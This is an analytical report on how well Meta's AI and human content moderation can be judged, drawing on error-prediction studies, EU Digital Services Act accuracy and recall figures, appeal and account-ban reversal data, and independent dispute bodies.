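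A second model can sometimes better choose which of an LLM's judgements to send to human reviewers. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict when an LLM was wrong, using the probabilities behind the LLM's answer, its stated confidence, and whether it reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. They tested the method with GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, on about 900 judgements of text, and assigned costs to human reviews and undetected mistakes.

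| Who decides | Share sent to people | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | None | $127 |
| People, when its confidence is low | 37–38% | $132–138 |
| People, when the second model predicts an error | 16% | $38 |

The simple confidence rule cost more than having no human review, because it sent people so many decisions that were already right. The second model had a smaller advantage on videos, where it cut the cost from $37 to $22 for GPT-4o mini and made no difference for Qwen3-14B. Asking the LLMs to reason step by step made them more confident but not more reliable.

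These costs assume that people correct every mistake they receive, which is optimistic if they can see the AI's answer. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) studied five people checking AI-generated video ads for defects. They accepted 75% of an AI judge's findings about how the product looked, although only 46% of its flags were correct according to people who labelled the ads without seeing the flags. The reviewers also agreed with each other more when they saw the AI's findings, which a company could mistake for better accuracy. Checking ads for defects is a different task from enforcing rules, but Meta's reviewers could be influenced in the same way if they see the AI's verdict before they decide.

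Confident mistakes are harder to catch because no person reviews them. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), models from GPT-4o's generation tried to identify fake product reviews written by AI. Their average confidence was about 86 out of 100, but the most accurate one was right only half the time. The models caught 9% of the fakes, while the study's human participants, who weren't professional moderators, caught 36%.

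The video-ad platform described in *RAVEN* (2025) looks for violations its AI missed by having people check random samples of the ads it let through. Meta needs similar checks for posts it removes from the review queue because a model classifies them with high confidence as not breaking the rules. Appeals from the people who posted them won't reveal these errors, since people don't appeal to have their own posts taken down.

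## What do appeals, audits and legally required reports show?

Outsiders can't repeat Meta's tests, but they can examine the accuracy figures that EU law now requires and see how often Meta and independent bodies reverse decisions after a complaint. The EU figures include an estimate of how much rule-breaking content Meta's software misses, and the complaints data cover banned accounts, which Meta's precision figures leave out. Neither source compares LLMs with human reviewers.

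### Two earlier checks

In 2019, at the company's request, a group of academics coordinated by Yale Law School reviewed how Meta, then called Facebook, measured its enforcement. They judged its main measures reasonable and suggested others, but they didn't recheck decisions on individual posts.

Internal documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former employee, included staff estimates that the company removed only 3% to 5% of hate speech on Facebook, the Wall Street Journal reported. Meta was publicly stressing that it found 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. Both figures could be right, because the proactive rate leaves out everything the company missed. Meta objected that the estimate ignored posts it had shown to fewer people instead of removing, and argued that prevalence was a better measure.

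### What EU law requires

The staff estimate was a form of recall, which the EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to publish. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a common template for their reports, starting with the second half of 2025. Platforms must give the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, broken down by type of system and by official EU language, and explain how they calculated these figures. They must also report how much rule-breaking content users see and how many moderators they have.

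The template isn't designed to compare AI with people. Platforms may report the accuracy of their human reviewers, but they don't have to. They must report how many measures they took solely by automated means and how many they took without automation, but the automated total includes both LLMs and older classifiers. Meta's overall figures combine the two. If Meta listed its LLMs as a separate type of system, readers could at least compare them with its older software.

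The act also requires an independent audit every year, at the platform's expense. Meta publishes the audits and its responses on its *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* page. The auditors assess whether Facebook and Instagram meet their legal duties. The law doesn't require AI to outperform human reviewers, so a platform could pass its audit even if its AI doesn't.

### How much Meta's software misses

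*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from the first reports to use the template, which cover July to December 2025. The platforms calculated these figures themselves.

| Platform | Precision of automated moderation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% |
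| Pinterest | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 98% | 94% |
| X | Over 99% | 99% |
| YouTube, users' content | 86% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 96% | Over 99% |

Taken literally, these figures mean that for every 100 rule-breaking items on Facebook, Meta's software caught 52 and removed about two items that broke no rules. On Instagram, it caught 73 and wrongly removed about two. That would leave many violations for better AI to find, particularly on Facebook.

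The ranking of platforms is much less reliable. YouTube's figure would mean that its software caught fewer than 2 of every 1,000 violations in users' content, yet the company reported taking action on about 30 million items on its own initiative. YouTube probably defined recall differently from the others. Facebook's low score may likewise reflect a more demanding test rather than worse software.

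Meta reports 100% accuracy for both apps after rounding. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions to leave innocent posts alone. High accuracy is easy to reach when few posts break the rules. If one post in 100 does, software that removes nothing is 99% accurate. With recall of 52% and precision of 96%, accuracy can round to 100% only if rule-breaking items make up about 1% or less of the total. If Meta calculated all three figures from the same posts, it must have included a broad range of content, not only posts that already looked suspicious.

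Like overall precision, overall recall mostly reflects the most common violations, such as spam. Suppose 900 of 1,000 violations are spam and 100 are hate speech. Software that catches 57% of the spam but only 5% of the hate speech has an overall recall of 52%. Facebook's 52% recall therefore doesn't show that Meta has fixed the problem its staff described in 2021.

These figures predate the March announcement, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a test of the new AI. A later rise in the recall of automated moderation would not necessarily mean that Meta catches more violations. Suppose software catches 52 of 100 violations and people catch another 20. If LLMs take over 15 of the cases that people would have caught, automated recall rises from 52% to 67%, but the total caught stays at 72.

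Combining these figures with Meta's voluntary precision data can also mislead. Meta's worldwide precision on Facebook was around 91% in mid-2026, below the 96% it gave for automated moderation in the EU. If software made 81% of removals, as it did on Facebook in the EU in early 2025, and was right 96% of the time, an overall precision of 91% would mean that only about 70% of the other removals were correct. This doesn't prove that people make more mistakes, because the figures cover different places and periods, and people get the cases that software couldn't settle.

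Readers can't use the EU's public database to separate AI decisions from human ones either. Platforms must file an entry there each time they restrict someone's content or account. Facebook and Instagram filed about 237 million entries for the second half of 2025 and classified none as fully automated, although their own reports describe extensive automation. Trujillo and colleagues nevertheless rate Meta's reports among the best of the eight platforms they studied. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages.

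Meta has since published its reports for the first half of 2026. According to Social Media Today, the company had about 5,900 moderators for the EU, down from about 7,700 in the reports it published in March. On Facebook, reports of hate speech fell by about 19% from the previous half-year, and reports of bullying by about 30%. Social Media Today suggests that people may be using Facebook less, but the number of monthly users in the EU barely changed, so each person would have to be using it less on average. Fewer reports could also mean that people saw less abuse, that Meta enforced its rules less, or that users had stopped reporting. The decline is therefore not evidence that AI has made up for the reduction in moderators.

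### What appeals can show

Before the template took effect, Meta used a different indicator, the automation overturn rate, which is the share of items software removed or restricted that Meta later restored. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), though Meta calls this measure only a rough guide.

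Suppose Meta removes 10,000 posts, 900 of them wrongly. Users appeal half of the wrongful removals and 5% of the other 9,100, and Meta decides every appeal correctly. It receives 905 appeals and restores 450 posts. The overturn rate, measured as a share of all removals, is 4.5%, half the true error rate of 9%, because users never appealed half of the wrongful removals. But about 50% of appeals succeed, far above the error rate, because users were more likely to appeal wrongful removals than correct ones.

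The Facebook data for the EU show how much the results depend on the rule, although the percentages are only approximate.

| Rule, January–June 2025 | Share of removals made by software | Restored posts as a share of complaints | Restored posts as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% | 2.8% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% | 2.5% |
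| Fraud and deception | 54% | 54% | 12.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 99% | 27% | 1.0% |

People made most of the decisions on threats and bullying, and complaints about those decisions succeeded much less often than complaints about decisions on nudity, nearly all of which software made. This could mean that people made fewer mistakes than Meta's older software. But reviewers can also repeat each other's mistakes because they follow the same guidance, whereas a person who checks software's decision may be the first to look at the post. That may be why reviewers upheld the removal of the bare-chested couple's pictures.

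Overturn rates by language are just as hard to interpret. On Facebook, they ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English and 23.1% in Italian. The rate for Irish was only 6.3%, but Meta had no Irish-language reviewers that year, so a wrongly removed post in Irish may have had little chance of reaching someone who understood it. All 24 rates were above the combined figure of 4.1%, so that figure must include many items outside the language breakdown that Meta rarely restored.

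EU users can also appeal when Meta shows their posts to fewer people. For sexual solicitation and explicit language, the number of these restrictions that Meta lifted was about 56% of the number of complaints it received about them. Software had imposed all of these restrictions. Outside the EU, employees' complaints about hidden "shadow-banning" are much harder to check against public data.

Complaints about content that Meta left up succeed less often. Meta received 1.9 million of them on Facebook and removed about 190,000 posts, or 10%. For ads and other business content, it received about 306,000 complaints and removed 803 items, fewer than three per 1,000 complaints. Many of the complaints may have been unfounded, but the low rate also fits the European Commission's view that Meta does too little about scam ads.

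The appeals process may prevent people from correcting mistakes. Weatherbed's *Instagram and Facebook are breaking the EU's illegal content rules* reports the Commission's separate preliminary finding that Meta had breached the act's rules on illegal content, moderation and transparency. One of the Commission's objections was that users couldn't explain their appeals or attach evidence. A photographer might need to do that to show that a tag in a photo was a credit and not an offer of sex.

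### Independent dispute bodies

Users in the EU can take a dispute to an independent body certified under the act, although its decisions don't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram and four other platforms. It accepts disputes about removed posts, suspended accounts and content left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases, according to the European Commission. By comparison, platforms of all kinds have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the companies' own systems since the law took effect.

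The figure is even higher in Appeals Centre Europe's first report. More than three-quarters of its decisions between November 2024 and August 2025 went against the platform, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. But this includes cases in which the platform didn't send the content, so the Centre ruled for the user without seeing it. Suppose that happens in 50 of 100 cases, and the Centre disagrees with the platform in half of the rest. It would overturn 75 decisions but have found a mistake in only 25. The other 50 would be overturned because the platform didn't cooperate, so they wouldn't show whether its AI or its reviewers were wrong.

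Even decisions based on the content aren't a fair sample. The 1,800 disputes covered three platforms, while Facebook alone received about 2.3 million complaints about removed posts in the same six months. People who go to an outside body are unusually determined and often have a stronger or more difficult case than most. The rulings are more useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes platforms make than for estimating how many they make. If these bodies recorded whether an LLM, an older classifier or a person had made each platform decision, the rulings could also show whether LLMs make different kinds of mistakes.

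### Wrongly banned accounts

A user who is wrongly banned can lose years of photos or a business page. Meta doesn't count wrongful bans in its precision figures, but it reports account bans and complaints in the EU. The last row of the table is Meta's totals minus the first two rows.

| Reason for banning a Facebook account, EU, January–June 2025 | Accounts banned | Complaints | Accounts restored after a complaint | Restored accounts as a share of bans |
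|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account integrity | 106.3 million | 2.8 million | 557,000 | 0.5% |
| Fraud and deception | 320,000 | 118,000 | 43,000 | 13% |
| All other reasons | 2.1 million | 844,000 | 262,000 | 12% |

Overall, Meta restored fewer than one account for every 100 it banned. That rate is low only because the first row is so large, and that row probably consists mostly of fake accounts, whose creators rarely complain. For fraud and all other reasons, Meta restored about one account for every eight it banned. It restored about 860,000 accounts in six months, or nearly 4,800 a day, and their owners couldn't use Facebook while they waited.

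As with removed posts, the number of restored accounts doesn't give the true error rate, but it shows that a precision of 96% for content is of little use for estimating the risk of a wrongful ban.

Partial bans cut people off from something they manage, such as an advertising account, but leave the rest of their access intact. These had an even higher reversal rate. Meta imposed 4.7 million on Facebook and Instagram in the EU, received about 123,000 complaints and restored access about 75,000 times, equal to 62% of the complaints.

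Software made 97% of the decisions to ban Facebook accounts in this period, before Meta began rolling out LLMs more widely. The figures are therefore evidence of mistakes by its older automation. This fits Meta's later statement that older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. To show that the new AI is better, Meta could report how many bans each system imposed and how many of those bans human reviewers later reversed.

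Comparable figures for the rest of the world are harder to find. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish the number of profiles, pages and accounts it restricts in each region and country, with reasons. Meta now considers its work on that recommendation complete, although it considers the recommendation only partly implemented, and refers readers to its EU reports.

The Board also agreed in the second half of 2025 to review Meta's approach to disabling accounts, its first review of this kind, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Meta published the report on 19 March 2026, the same day it promised that people would still decide appeals over disabled accounts. The Board can use a review to assess whether Meta explains its bans clearly and gives users a fair chance to respond, but it would need a representative sample of bans to estimate how often Meta bans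 the wrong person. Meta doesn't have to follow the Board's policy recommendations.

### "Junk" tips about child abuse

Mistakes can also affect the police. US companies must report apparent child sexual abuse on their services to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the tips on to investigators. Meta includes these tips in its integrity reports as part of its work to protect young people. But in New Mexico's trial against the company, testimony described many of its tips as "junk".

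Useless tips waste investigators' time, but AI doesn't necessarily cause them. A classifier or a human reviewer may have misread a picture, or Meta may have chosen to report doubtful cases because failing to report a real one can bring a large fine. Companies can state on the reporting form whether a person viewed the file. Comparing the share of useless tips among files that a person viewed and files that no person viewed would help show whether automation was responsible, if both groups contained similar cases.
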